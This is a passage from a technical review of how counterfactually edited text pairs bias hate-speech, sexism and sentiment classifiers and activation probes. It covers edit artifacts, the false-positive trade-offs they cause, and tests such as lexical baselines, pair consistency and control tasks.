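If edits make identity terms predict the label, a classifier trained on them should wrongly flag harmless posts that mention a group. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* tested this in 2022 by training logistic regression and BERT models on either originals alone or a mix of originals and revisions. The hate speech mix was half revisions, and the sexism mix was the one described above.

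They tested the models on posts from other collections and kept only posts containing a gender word (for sexism) or an identity term (for hate speech). This left 1,178 sexist and 1,046 non-sexist posts, and 625 hateful and 865 harmless ones. None of the test posts were edits. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of harmless posts a model flagged, and the miss rate is the share of sexist or hateful posts it failed to flag.

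| Concept and model | False positives, originals only | False positives, with revisions | Misses, originals only | Misses, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

False positives rose in every row. BERT's false positive rate for sexism rose from 0.16 to 0.37, which means it flagged about 220 more harmless posts out of 1,046. Its rate for hate speech rose from 0.36 to 0.43, or about 60 more posts out of 865. These errors matter in moderation because the flagged posts may come from people reporting abuse or describing their own experience of it.

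The miss rates fell just as consistently. BERT trained on originals flagged 36% of the sexist posts and 16% of the harmless ones, a gap of 20 points. With revisions, it flagged 67% and 37%, a gap of 30 points. For hate speech, the gap grew from 20 to 33 points. The models trained on revisions were better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, but they were also much more likely to flag any post that names a group.

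Part of the rise in false positives could come simply from a greater tendency to flag posts. Every post in this test contains an identity term, so a larger weight on such terms increases the scores of harmful and harmless posts alike. Raising the threshold for flagging a post would remove some of the added false positives. The study compares the models at one threshold each and doesn't report false positives at equal miss rates, so we can't tell how many would remain.

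False positives rose less on hate speech than on sexism for BERT, which is consistent with two-way editing being safer. However, the order is reversed for logistic regression, and the two sets also differ in their editors, size and share of revisions. Training a model on only one direction of the hate speech edits would be a cleaner comparison.

### An exception on HateCheck

The researchers also used HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech classifiers. Eleven of its 29 test types contain harmless text that is easy to mistake for hate. For sexism, they used the 509 cases that mention women or use other gender words.

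| Concept and model | False positives, originals only | False positives, with revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Three of the four models again flagged more harmless cases after training on revisions. The BERT model for hate speech flagged far fewer, and its miss rate fell from 0.35 to 0.13. To find out why, the researchers read cases that only the model trained on originals got wrong, including friendly remarks about minorities such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate speech edits change polarity words, so the researchers suggest that the revisions taught BERT to recognise friendly remarks.

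The word weights in the earlier study support this explanation. In the logistic regression trained on original hate speech data, "love" was the strongest sign of hate, with a weight of 11.32, and "loves", "likes" and "nice" were also in the top 20. The annotators were trying to fool a classifier, so they probably wrote hateful messages in friendly words. A model trained on those messages would learn to associate friendly words with hate. When the training data included revisions, all four words dropped out of the top 20. The edits had corrected an artifact of the originals, and BERT could then use the friendly words in context, but logistic regression still relied on the names of groups.

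HateCheck may also resemble the training data. Vidgen and colleagues say that their second-round prompts to annotators target weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests, and they found 21 near-identical texts in the two collections. But this similarity affects the originals too, so it doesn't readily explain why adding revisions made such a difference.

### Mixing types of edit

If changing identity terms causes the false positives, other kinds of edits should cause fewer. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* compares models trained on data in which 20% of the examples were revisions. These revisions either changed gender words or identity terms, used other methods such as negation, or were an equal mix of the two. On HateCheck, BERT models trained on the gender and identity edits had the highest false positive rates for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, the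 mixed set lowered the false positive rate without lowering the overall score.

The ranking was less clear on posts from other collections. On held-out original texts with gender words from the sexism data, BERT's false positive rate was 0.29 after training on gender-word edits, 0.27 after other edits and 0.25 after the mixture. For hate speech, the corresponding rates were 0.08, 0.00 and 0.02, but only 40 of the held-out texts were harmless, so the model made three, zero and one errors.

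The differences for sexism are small compared with another gap in the same results. The main sexism model, trained on 25% revisions of all kinds, had a false positive rate of 0.41 on those held-out texts. With the same tuning settings, the model trained on 20% revisions without gender-word edits had a rate of 0.27. Either the extra five percentage points of revisions matter a great deal or the rates vary widely between training runs. The paper doesn't report the variation between runs, so readers can't tell which.

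## How a probe can succeed on edited pairs without reading the concept

Classifiers trained on edited sexist and hateful messages came to rely on group names because the editors had made those names predict the label. A probe on a language model's activations can go wrong in a similar way, because subtracting one text's activations from those of its pair keeps the effects of everything the editor changed.

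### What the average difference contains

A simple model that treats a text's activations as a sum of separate contributions helps to work out which edit artifacts end up in the probe. The content, such as the plot and the reviewer's style, contributes c. A positive label adds s, which the researcher hopes to find. Editing adds a mark, meaning whatever distinguishes a revised text from a natural text with the same content and label. The mark is eₚ if the editor made the text positive and eₙ if the editor made it negative.

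| Original text | Activations of the positive text | Activations of the negative text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | c + s + eₚ (revised) | c (original) | s + eₚ |
| Positive | c + s (original) | c + eₙ (revised) | s − eₙ |

If editors work equally often in both directions, the average difference is

d = s + (eₚ − eₙ)/2

The content cancels out, along with any artifact that edits in both directions share. For example, if every edit leaves an awkward phrase and makes the text four tokens longer, awkwardness and length contribute equally to eₚ and eₙ, so they cancel.

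An artifact stays in d if it depends on the direction of the edit. Suppose editors who make a review negative use one more "not" than natural negative reviews contain, while editors who make a review positive use the natural number. Half the effect of a "not" then remains in d, with a negative sign. Polarity words are a bigger problem because their marks point in opposite directions. Extra uses of "great" belong to eₚ and extra uses of "terrible" belong to eₙ, so subtracting one mark from the other strengthens the contrast between the two words.

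Real networks don't add up contributions as neatly as in this illustration. "Not" has one effect before "recommended" and another before "a slapstick comedy", and the size of s may also differ from text to text. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs that keep an event fixed while the sentiment changes. It takes the difference in activations within each event and examines whether that difference depends on how the language is used, in addition to a direction that all the pairs share. The formula allows some variation of this kind because it only involves averages, but s must have the same average in both rows of the table.

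The researcher observes only d and can't tell from the pairs alone how much of it is s. More pairs from the same editors make the estimate of d more precise but don't remove the artifacts.

The formula describes probes built from averages, but many researchers train a logistic regression instead. The two methods can find nearly the same direction. In GPT-2 small's first layer, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the average difference and the logistic regression weights, where 1 means the same direction. The sentences used for that comparison came from a template and differed in only a few words. On long reviews the two directions could differ more, because logistic regression can give less weight to directions in which the content varies a lot.

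### Pairs edited in one direction

The sexism pairs all run from sexist to non-sexist. Let s now stand for what sexism adds to the activations, and e for the mark of editing. The sexist original is c + s and its revision is c + e, so

d = s − e

All the edits run in one direction, so nothing in e cancels out. The probe retains the full effect of awkward phrasing, changes in length and editors' favourite replacements, such as "grownups".

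A probe like this can classify every pair correctly and still fail on ordinary text. For simplicity, suppose we ignore the content, and s and e are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 2. The probe's score for a text is the dot product of d with the text's activations. A sexist original then scores 1 and a non-sexist revision scores −4, so the natural threshold is halfway between them, at −1.5. A harmless, unedited message scores 0, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as sexist. This error occurs whenever e is longer than s.

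Samory and colleagues used revisions for only half of the non-sexist training texts, and ordinary non-sexist messages for the rest. Let the average content be cₛ for the sexist originals and cₒ for the ordinary messages. The difference between the two class averages becomes

d = s − e/2 + (cₛ − cₒ)/2

This halves the mark of editing but also restores half of the topic difference between sexist tweets and other tweets. That is consistent with "football" remaining a sign of sexism.

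### When the concept's contribution is only words

Suppose the editors leave no marks at all, so that d equals s. The probe may still respond only to polarity words. In the simplest case, each token's activations depend on that token alone, and the researcher averages them over the text. If vᵥ is the vector for word v, and fᵥ⁺ and fᵥ⁻ are the average shares of that word in positive and negative texts, then

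s = Σ (fᵥ⁺ − fᵥ⁻)vᵥ

The probe's score for a text is then an average of fixed word weights, so it is a lexical baseline. A linear classifier that counts words got 91.2% of the revised film reviews right, so such a probe could do very well on them. In a real language model, each layer also combines information from different words. The probe may use some of this combined information, but its accuracy on edited pairs doesn't show how much.

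*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* looked for a sentiment direction in older models in 2023. Hollinsworth, Tigges and colleagues published a later version in 2024 as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*. The researchers used a template about a film rather than human-edited pairs. They filled it with either a positive adjective and verb, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or a negative adjective and verb. They then compared the activations at the adjective, so the direction they found started out as a difference between words, and they had to test separately whether it captured anything more.

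One test used 27 examples of negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the sentiment score at such a word reflected the word alone, so "doubt" scored as negative. By the tenth layer, the score from the average-difference direction had changed sign in 89% of the examples. Directions found by the same method can therefore track the word alone in an early layer and the word in context in a later one. The set is small, but the effect is large, and a list of word weights could not produce it.

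Another test used phrases from real film reviews. The researchers made 460 pairs, each with a positive and a negative phrase of the same token length, using only phrases that Pythia 1.4B already classified correctly. They replaced the component of one phrase's activations along the sentiment direction with the other phrase's component. If the model relies on that direction, its classification should flip. The table gives the share of classifications that flipped.

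| Method for finding the direction | Template sentences | Phrases from real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Direction trained to flip the model's output | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

The average difference has some influence on real text, since a random direction has almost none, but it flipped far fewer verdicts on real text than on the template sentences it came from. The researchers changed one layer at a time, and some of the sentiment may have reached the output by other routes, so 17.4% doesn't mean the direction captures only a sixth of the sentiment.

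The researchers also found sentiment stored at commas. They tested a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, on reviews it had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it from the commas alone lowered it to 82%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have moved the information there from other words. That information could be a judgement about the clause or a tally of its polarity words, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

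### Guessing the original label and reversing it

A classifier can also label edited pairs correctly without using the meaning of the edited words. It could predict the original label from words that the editor left unchanged, such as "romantic", and reverse that prediction if the text looks edited.

Kaushik and colleagues tested how much classifiers can learn about sentiment from the words that editors left unchanged. They deleted the edited passages from the original reviews used for training, trained their five classifiers on what was left, and tested them on complete original reviews. The remaining text was compatible with either label, since the editors had kept it when they reversed the sentiment.

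| Classifier | Accuracy on original reviews |
|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 60.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 59.1% |
| SVM | 57.8% |
| ELMo-LSTM | 50.3% |
| BERT | 49.2% |

With 488 test reviews, chance would rarely produce a score above 55%, so the first three classifiers learned something, while the scores of the ELMo-LSTM and BERT are no different from guessing. The best score may slightly misstate how useful context is, because the test reviews still contained the passages that the researchers had cut from the training texts. If the Bi-LSTM learned from a "great" that an editor had overlooked, it could use that word in an edited passage of a test review.

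The reversal gives the right answer when both steps succeed and also when both fail. If the guess about the original label is right with probability a, the judgement of edit status is right with probability b, and the errors are independent, the accuracy is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

With a = 0.602 from the Bi-LSTM and b = 0.796 from Schmaltz's detector of edited reviews, this comes to 56%. A perfect detector of edits would raise it only to 60.2%.

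Context may reveal more than this. In a later noise experiment by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, the SVM trained without the edited words predicted the label before editing for 76.7% of the originals and 82.9% of the revisions. With these figures, the reversal would reach about 68%. One experiment deleted the edited words and the other replaced them, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap for a classifier that counts words. Either way, the reversal is much weaker than reading the polarity words.

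A linear probe also can't perform the reversal, even if it has both pieces of information. Let x be 1 if the original was positive and −1 if it was negative, and let y be 1 for a revised text and −1 for an original. The current label is positive when x and y differ. A linear score has the form ux + vy + t, and it must be above zero for both positive cases:

u − v + t > 0 and −u + v + t > 0

Adding these gives t > 0. It must be below zero for both negative cases:

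u + v + t < 0 and −u − v + t < 0

Adding these gives t < 0, a contradiction. A linear rule can get at most three of the four cases right, which would lower the 56% to about 53%.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) describes the same obstacle in safety monitoring. A monitor may have one score for a request's risk and another for whether the model refused it. The failures are answering a risky request and refusing a harmless one, so the monitor has to detect a mismatch. A linear combination of the two scores can't express this properly, but a quadratic one can. The reversal shortcut is therefore mainly a concern for probes with extra layers and for models whose own weights change in training, such as Kaushik and colleagues' BERT classifier. A linear probe could use the shortcut only if the language model had already combined the two cues in its activations, and there's no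 obvious reason it would.

### Training on revisions without their originals

Schmaltz split up edited pairs to test what classifiers gain from them. The sentiment classifier used filters on top of BERT's fixed activations, the same design Schmaltz trained to recognise edited reviews. One training set held 1,707 original reviews and their revisions. Another kept the revisions but replaced their originals with the same number of unrelated original reviews. If the pairing matters, the classifier should do much worse when trained on the second set.

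Schmaltz tested the classifiers on original reviews, crowd workers' revisions, the contrast set written by researchers, and 4,750 tweets, half of them positive. The table gives the percentage each classifier got right.

| Training data | Originals | Crowd workers' revisions | Contrast set | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 92.8 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| 1,700 originals with their revisions | 90.6 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 64.2 |
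| 1,700 unrelated originals and 1,700 revisions | 89.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 75.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 93.0 | 87.9 | 81.4 | 72.0 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions of some of them | 93.0 | 94.3 | 90.0 | 66.9 |
| 17,300 unrelated originals and 1,700 revisions | 93.0 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 76.5 |

In the smaller sets, pairing made little difference to results on edited text. Unpaired revisions produced 7.0 of the 7.8 points gained on crowd workers' revisions and 8.8 of the 10.6 points gained on the contrast set. Schmaltz concludes that the matched originals add little and that much of the improvement comes from the particular language of the revised reviews, which suggests that the classifier improves on revisions largely because it has seen how they are written.

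But unpaired revisions also break the link between context words and the label. An unedited word such as "romantic" is associated with one label in the originals and about equally strongly with the other in the revisions, so the two associations cancel in an equal mixture, even if the revisions were made from different originals. They cancel only on average in unpaired texts, whereas pairing makes the cancellation exact, even for an actor's name that occurs in a single review, so one would expect about the small advantage that the paired set has. The result therefore fits either explanation, that the classifier learned the language of revisions or that it stopped relying on context.

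The larger sets give Schmaltz's explanation some support. If 60% of the originals containing "romantic" are favourable, the share is still about 58% after 1,700 revisions join 19,000 originals, so the revisions cancel hardly any of the imbalance. Yet accuracy on the contrast set rose by 8.6 points with paired revisions and by 6.7 points with unpaired ones. Another possible explanation is that revisions are the training texts in which context misleads the classifier, so it has to give more weight to the opinion words to classify them correctly. A few hundred such texts might be enough for it to learn this. One result from the larger sets also goes against Schmaltz's explanation, because unpaired texts gave only 2.3 of the 6.4 points gained on crowd workers' revisions, so the pairing mattered there.

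Tweets are a better test of whether the classifier learned something general about sentiment, because nobody had edited them. Training on pairs raised accuracy on the contrast set to 93.0% but lowered accuracy on tweets from 77.8% to 64.2%. A researcher who looked only at edited reviews would have chosen the pairs, which gave the lowest accuracy on tweets of the three smaller training sets.

Schmaltz suspects that the classifier depended on the exact words that editors insert and remove. Its version of BERT distinguishes capital from lowercase letters, and few of those words appear in the same form in tweets. Consistent with this, the drop almost disappears with a smaller version of BERT that ignores capitals (75.7% with originals only, 73.5% with pairs and 75.2% with unpaired revisions). With the larger training sets, the revisions raised this version's score from 68.5% to 72.6% with pairs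 and to 76.9% with unpaired revisions.

The classifier also gives each word a sentiment score, and Schmaltz checked how well the words it marked as positive in the original reviews matched the words that editors had changed. The measure runs from 0 to 100 and penalises false alarms more than misses. Random marking scored 6.0, the classifier trained only on originals 10.5, the one trained with unpaired revisions 15.8, and the one trained on pairs 20.1. Much of the advantage of pairs came from the classifier's threshold, however. After Schmaltz adjusted the threshold on 245 reviews, paired and unpaired training both scored 32.4, against 26.2 for originals only.

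Kaushik and colleagues found the opposite on tweets from the same collection. All five of their classifiers did better after training on pairs than on the same number of originals. BERT rose from 79.3% to 82.9% and Naive Bayes from 64.6% to 73.9%. They used a version of BERT that ignores capitals, adjusted all of its weights during training, and tested on a different part of the collection. The large drop in Schmaltz's experiment is therefore not a general effect of edited pairs. His experiment does show that a classifier trained on fixed activations, which is close to a probe, can get better at edited text while getting much worse at other text.

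### Probes of newer language models

Schmaltz's experiment used human-edited pairs, but with BERT. Much of the recent work on newer models uses other kinds of text, so it applies to edited pairs only by analogy. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* is an exception, using human-edited restaurant reviews with GPT-2 and Llama 2. The studies of harmful prompts mostly use existing collections, in which harmful prompts have no harmless counterparts.

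Wang and colleagues trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes barely beat word counts on familiar data, and on two unfamiliar collections of malicious prompts they recognised at most 43.4%, and sometimes none. Probes reached 94% to 98% on familiar data even in the first layer, where the model has done little to combine words into a larger meaning.

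In the next experiment, GPT-4o made something similar to edited pairs by replacing the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones and keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. They had apparently learned the form of the malicious prompts, which the edit preserved. A probe trained on such pairs couldn't use the form to tell the two texts apart, because both would share it.

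The edits introduce their own artifacts. GPT-4o was instructed to replace harmful words with harmless ones that look or sound like them, and the instructions included "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A probe might flag "lauder clothes" because it closely resembles the original phrase, or because it is strange.

When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions more freely, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that the probes depend on the form of instructions. But the same kind of probe also classified most unfamiliar malicious prompts as harmless, so it may classify anything unlike its malicious training prompts that way. If so, the freer rewording would have made the texts less like those training prompts, and the recovery would be weak evidence about which pattern the probe had learned.

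Probes can also respond to individual words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Edited pairs would not remove this weakness, because "kill" is the kind of word an editor would change.

When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly, the models labelled at least 96.5% of the malicious prompts in two collections as malicious. The probes had therefore missed information that was available. This comparison covers the unmodified prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models would also have labelled the edited ones as harmless.

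A failure on new data doesn't prove that a probe relied on shortcuts. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) discusses an earlier study by Fomin in which classifiers for malicious prompts scored 8 to 16 points lower on collections left out of training. Features that identify a particular dataset did not turn out to cause the gap. The size of the failure also depends on the test. When David and Fomin trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on several collections and left out HarmBench, one of the two collections on which Wang and colleagues' probes had failed, the probes scored about 81 on it. This score is the percentage of cases in which a random malicious prompt ranks above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. Unlike Wang and colleagues' figures, it doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe that ranks prompts fairly well can score well even if its threshold is in the wrong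 place.

David and Fomin also added a short request after each prompt, asking the model to classify the prompt. This raised Llama's average score by 3.8 points when the classes were "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 points when they were "A" and "B", so the gain can't come from harmful vocabulary in the request. They still don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

For toxicity and other safety labels, Lee and Kondor found that classifiers based on word frequencies do well on some standard tests, especially when the same telling keywords appear in the training and test texts. The classifiers did much worse when they held the keywords out or matched the vocabulary of the two classes. They conclude that, in the available tests, some concepts can be detected mostly from words, while others require more. They also transferred sentiment probes between Pythia models of different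 sizes with almost no loss. This transfer is good evidence that the models represent the same thing in similar ways, but a probe that only detects polarity words would transfer just as well.

Emotion falls in between. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe had to choose among ten emotions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Nearest class average, using activations | 52.1% |
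| Probe on the initial token embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word frequencies | 54.6% |
| Best probe, at layer 11 | 63.6% |

Word frequencies alone gave 83% of the best probe's gain over guessing. The nearest-average method assigns a text to the emotion whose average activations are closest to the text's own. With two classes, this is equivalent to using the average difference d with a threshold halfway between the class averages. The nearest-average method did slightly worse than word frequencies, so its result alone would give no evidence that the activations contain anything beyond vocabulary, although the best probe shows that they do.

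Other probes outperform word-based classifiers more clearly. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared its probe with a word-frequency classifier, the strongest of several designs, trained on the same artificial conversations. The classifier did much worse than the probe on other datasets. *Structured but Silent* also compared its probes with stronger text classifiers on the queries with misleading surface cues. The probes predicted the targeted part of the label correctly 79.1% of the time. A classifier using short word sequences and one using sentence embeddings, which summarise a sentence's meaning, both scored about 62%.

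## Tests and editing designs that separate the edit from the concept

The simplest check is to train a lexical baseline on the same edited pairs as the probe and test both on the same held-out pairs. If the baseline matches the probe, words alone, such as polarity words, negators or identity terms, could explain the score. A higher score for the probe may only mean that the baseline is poor. A baseline that counts single words can't use "not recommended" as a unit, so it should also count short word sequences.

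### Showing a classifier only the changed words

A narrower baseline uses only the words the editor changed. Schmaltz finds these words by comparing the two texts of a pair and marking each deletion and insertion. A researcher can train a classifier on the deleted words with the original review's label and the inserted words with the revision's label. If this classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that it relates the changed words to their context.

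Some changed words are misleading out of context. In one of Schmaltz's examples, an editor making a favourable review unfavourable deletes the "not" from "to think this could not happen", so "not" counts as a favourable word. When an editor only inserts words, the original contributes no changed words, which leaves an empty text. If editors mostly insert words to make reviews unfavourable, the classifier could learn to label empty texts as favourable.

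A high score for this classifier isn't by itself evidence of a problem, because the edit reversed the label. A person who saw only "great" become "terrible" would also guess correctly. The pairs the classifier gets wrong are more informative, since they are likely to include edits such as sarcastic quotation marks and "supposed to be". A probe that represents sentiment should still do well on these pairs if people can label them reliably.

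### Four accuracies instead of one

Overall accuracy averages over positive originals, negative originals, positive revisions and negative revisions. Reporting the four separately takes no extra work, and different artifacts produce different patterns. If a few polarity words predict the label better after editing, a probe that relies on them does better on revisions than on originals. If a probe relies on the blunt phrasing of negative revisions, it does well on those and poorly on negative originals. The sexism edits only turn sexist text into non-sexist text, so a probe that only detects editing fails on the non-sexist originals. The collection has no sexist revisions, so the researcher can't check the fourth group.

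The crowd workers' IMDb test set has only 488 pairs, or about 244 texts in each group. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error for one group is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 244), or 2.3 percentage points, so a gap of five points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

### Getting both texts of a pair right

Gardner and colleagues count a model as correct on a contrast set only if it labels every text in the set correctly. For edited pairs, this measure is pair consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both texts correctly. A classifier that always gives both texts in a pair the same label has 50% accuracy and zero consistency.

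Accuracy limits which values of consistency are possible, as Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, show. With n pairs and a right answers among the 2n texts, the number of fully correct pairs lies between

max(0, a − n) and a/2 (rounded down)

Above 50% accuracy, consistency is lowest when no pair contains two errors, and highest when errors come in twos.

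BERT got 93.8% of the original IMDb reviews and 84.2% of the researchers' revisions right, so its consistency, the share of pairs in which it got both texts right, should be at least 78.0%. Gardner and colleagues report 77.8%, slightly below this minimum, perhaps because they measured accuracy on the originals with a different set of reviews. Hardly any pair can have contained two errors. If BERT's roughly 107 errors had fallen at random among the 976 texts, about six pairs would have contained two. Since the texts in a pair have opposite labels, a single error means that BERT gave both the same label.

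Johnson and Marasović turn this comparison with chance into a score. If right answers fall at random, the probability of exactly c fully correct pairs is

P(c | a) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities up to the observed number of correct pairs. For 100 pairs, a model with 130 right answers and 45 correct pairs scores 93.0%, while a model with 150 right answers and 55 correct pairs scores 37.1%. The second model is better on both counts, but its right answers fall in the same pair less often than chance would predict. The calculation treats all texts as equally difficult, which they rarely are.

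Low relative consistency counts against a probe because it suggests that the probe relies on words that both texts share, such as those about plot or genre. Edit artifacts can raise consistency, since a probe that only distinguishes "great" from "terrible" gets both texts right whenever an editor swaps those words. Even a classifier that only counts words can therefore be highly consistent. When Kaushik and colleagues trained Naive Bayes on pairs, it got 86.1% of the originals and 91.2% of the revisions right, so its consistency was at least 77.3%. That lower bound is about the same as BERT's consistency on the researchers' contrast set, although BERT had trained only on originals.

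### Polarity words that the probe hasn't seen

A researcher can test whether a probe has learned only particular words by dividing the polarity words into two lists, then using one list in the training pairs and the other in the test pairs. If the probe's accuracy falls to chance on the test pairs, it has learned only the polarity words it was trained on.

This split is hard to make with long reviews. If a pair contains six different polarity words and each is equally likely to be on either list, the chance that all six are on the training list is 1 in 64, which would leave about 27 of the 1,707 training pairs. Datasets of short texts lose far fewer pairs. One could instead separate only the words that editors changed, but the unchanged polarity words can still overlap.

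An invented example shows why it helps to combine this split with the four accuracies. A sentiment probe classifies 90% of 800 test texts correctly. The texts form 400 pairs, half edited in each direction. In each group of 200 texts, 150 contain a polarity word that also occurs in the training data, and 50 contain only new polarity words. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Texts | With familiar polarity words | With only new polarity words | All |
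|---|---|---|---|
| Positive originals | 145 of 150 | 40 of 50 | 185 of 200 |
| Negative originals | 142 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 152 of 200 |
| Positive revisions | 148 of 150 | 42 of 50 | 190 of 200 |
| Negative revisions | 149 of 150 | 44 of 50 | 193 of 200 |
| Total | 584 of 600 | 136 of 200 | 720 of 800 |

On originals with only new polarity words, the probe is right 50 times out of 100. It calls 40 of the 50 positive texts positive, but it also calls 40 of the 50 negative texts positive, so its answers are unrelated to the sentiment. Finding this failure requires splitting the results by both edit status and words, because either split alone suggests a probe with only some weaknesses. Split by edit status, it gets 84% of the originals and 96% of the revisions right. Split by words, it gets 68% of the texts with only new polarity words right and 97% of the rest.

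The probe still correctly classifies 86 of the 100 revisions with new words. In this example, it has learned to recognise the awkward phrasing that editors leave in negative revisions, and it labels most other texts without familiar words positive. Pair consistency would not reveal this, because with 720 of the 800 texts classified correctly, at least 320 of the 400 pairs (80%) must be fully correct.

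A purely lexical probe could still pass the test. Language models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, so a probe trained on "terrible" may respond to "dreadful" without using the rest of the sentence. A baseline that averages word embeddings can show how well a probe would perform using this similarity alone.

### Matching the lengths

If texts with one label are longer, the simplest remedy is to keep only pairs whose two texts have the same number of tokens, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with their phrases from film reviews. A probe that used length as a cue should then lose accuracy, and the researcher can compare this loss with the loss on an equally large random sample of pairs.

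Exact length matching changes the mix of edits. Replacing "great" with "terrible" leaves the number of words the same, while inserting "not" or "supposed to be" doesn't, so matching removes many insertions and keeps the swapped polarity words. This weakens the length artifact but strengthens the one from polarity words. Balancing the length differences is better. For every pair in which the positive text is four tokens longer, the researcher keeps one in which the negative text is four tokens longer. Length then no longer predicts the label, and the insertions remain. This requires enough edits in both directions, which a dataset edited in only one direction may not have.

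### Edits that leave the label unchanged

Researchers can measure the effect of editing alone, which these checks don't, by asking the same annotators to change about as many words as before while keeping the writer's opinion. A good sentiment probe should give nearly all these texts the same label as their originals. If its score moves towards "negative" whenever someone edits a positive review this way, the probe is responding to the editing.

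The new texts can also replace the originals in training. In the additive model used earlier, a sexist original is c + s (content plus sexism) and its non-sexist revision is c + e (content plus the mark of editing). Now suppose an annotator also rewrites the original so that it stays sexist, giving c + s + e′. The difference between the two edited texts is

(c + s + e′) − (c + e) = s + e′ − e

If both kinds of editing leave the same mark, only s remains. One-way editing would then do much less harm, because edit status would no longer predict the label.

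In practice, e′ and e will differ. Editors produce phrases such as "now less than ever" when they force an opposite opinion into someone else's sentence, which an editor who keeps the opinion doesn't have to do. Replacing "terrible" with "dreadful" also leaves a different trace from replacing "great" with "terrible". The control therefore probably underestimates the artifacts. At the $0.65 per revision that Kaushik and colleagues paid, one extra edit for each of their 2,440 reviews would cost about $1,600.

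CondaQA, a reading comprehension dataset described by Johnson and Marasović, comes close to this design. For each passage with a negation, annotators wrote one version that paraphrases the negation, one that changes what it applies to, and one that removes it. Automatic paraphrases would be cheaper, but they would contain the paraphrasing program's patterns rather than the annotators'.

### What control tasks measure

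Control tasks address a different problem, that a powerful probe may learn the labels by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that use activations from ELMo, an older language model, to predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random type and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorising each word's assigned type. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

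| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control, so it mainly gives the probe more capacity to memorise. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) raises the same concern, that a probe could link "walk" directly to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence.

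A sentiment probe that links "terrible" directly to "negative" seems to have the same fault, but a control task is unlikely to catch it. The control task gives unrelated labels to words with similar meanings, so the probe must learn each word separately. In the real task, "terrible", "awful" and "dreadful" have the same label and similar activations, so a single direction can cover them. A linear probe can therefore respond only to polarity words even if it is too simple to memorise thousands of random labels.

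Random labels for whole reviews are even less useful. No probe can predict them for new reviews, so the control accuracy is about 50%. A probe with 90% accuracy therefore has a selectivity of 40 points, whether it responds to sentiment or to editors' favourite words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. With edited pairs, that inference fails because the activations also encode the artifact, and a simple probe can use either.

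Other researchers object to control tasks on more general grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one type in the control, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Its method reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This takes the probe's complexity into account, but an artifact that makes labels easy to predict also reduces that number.

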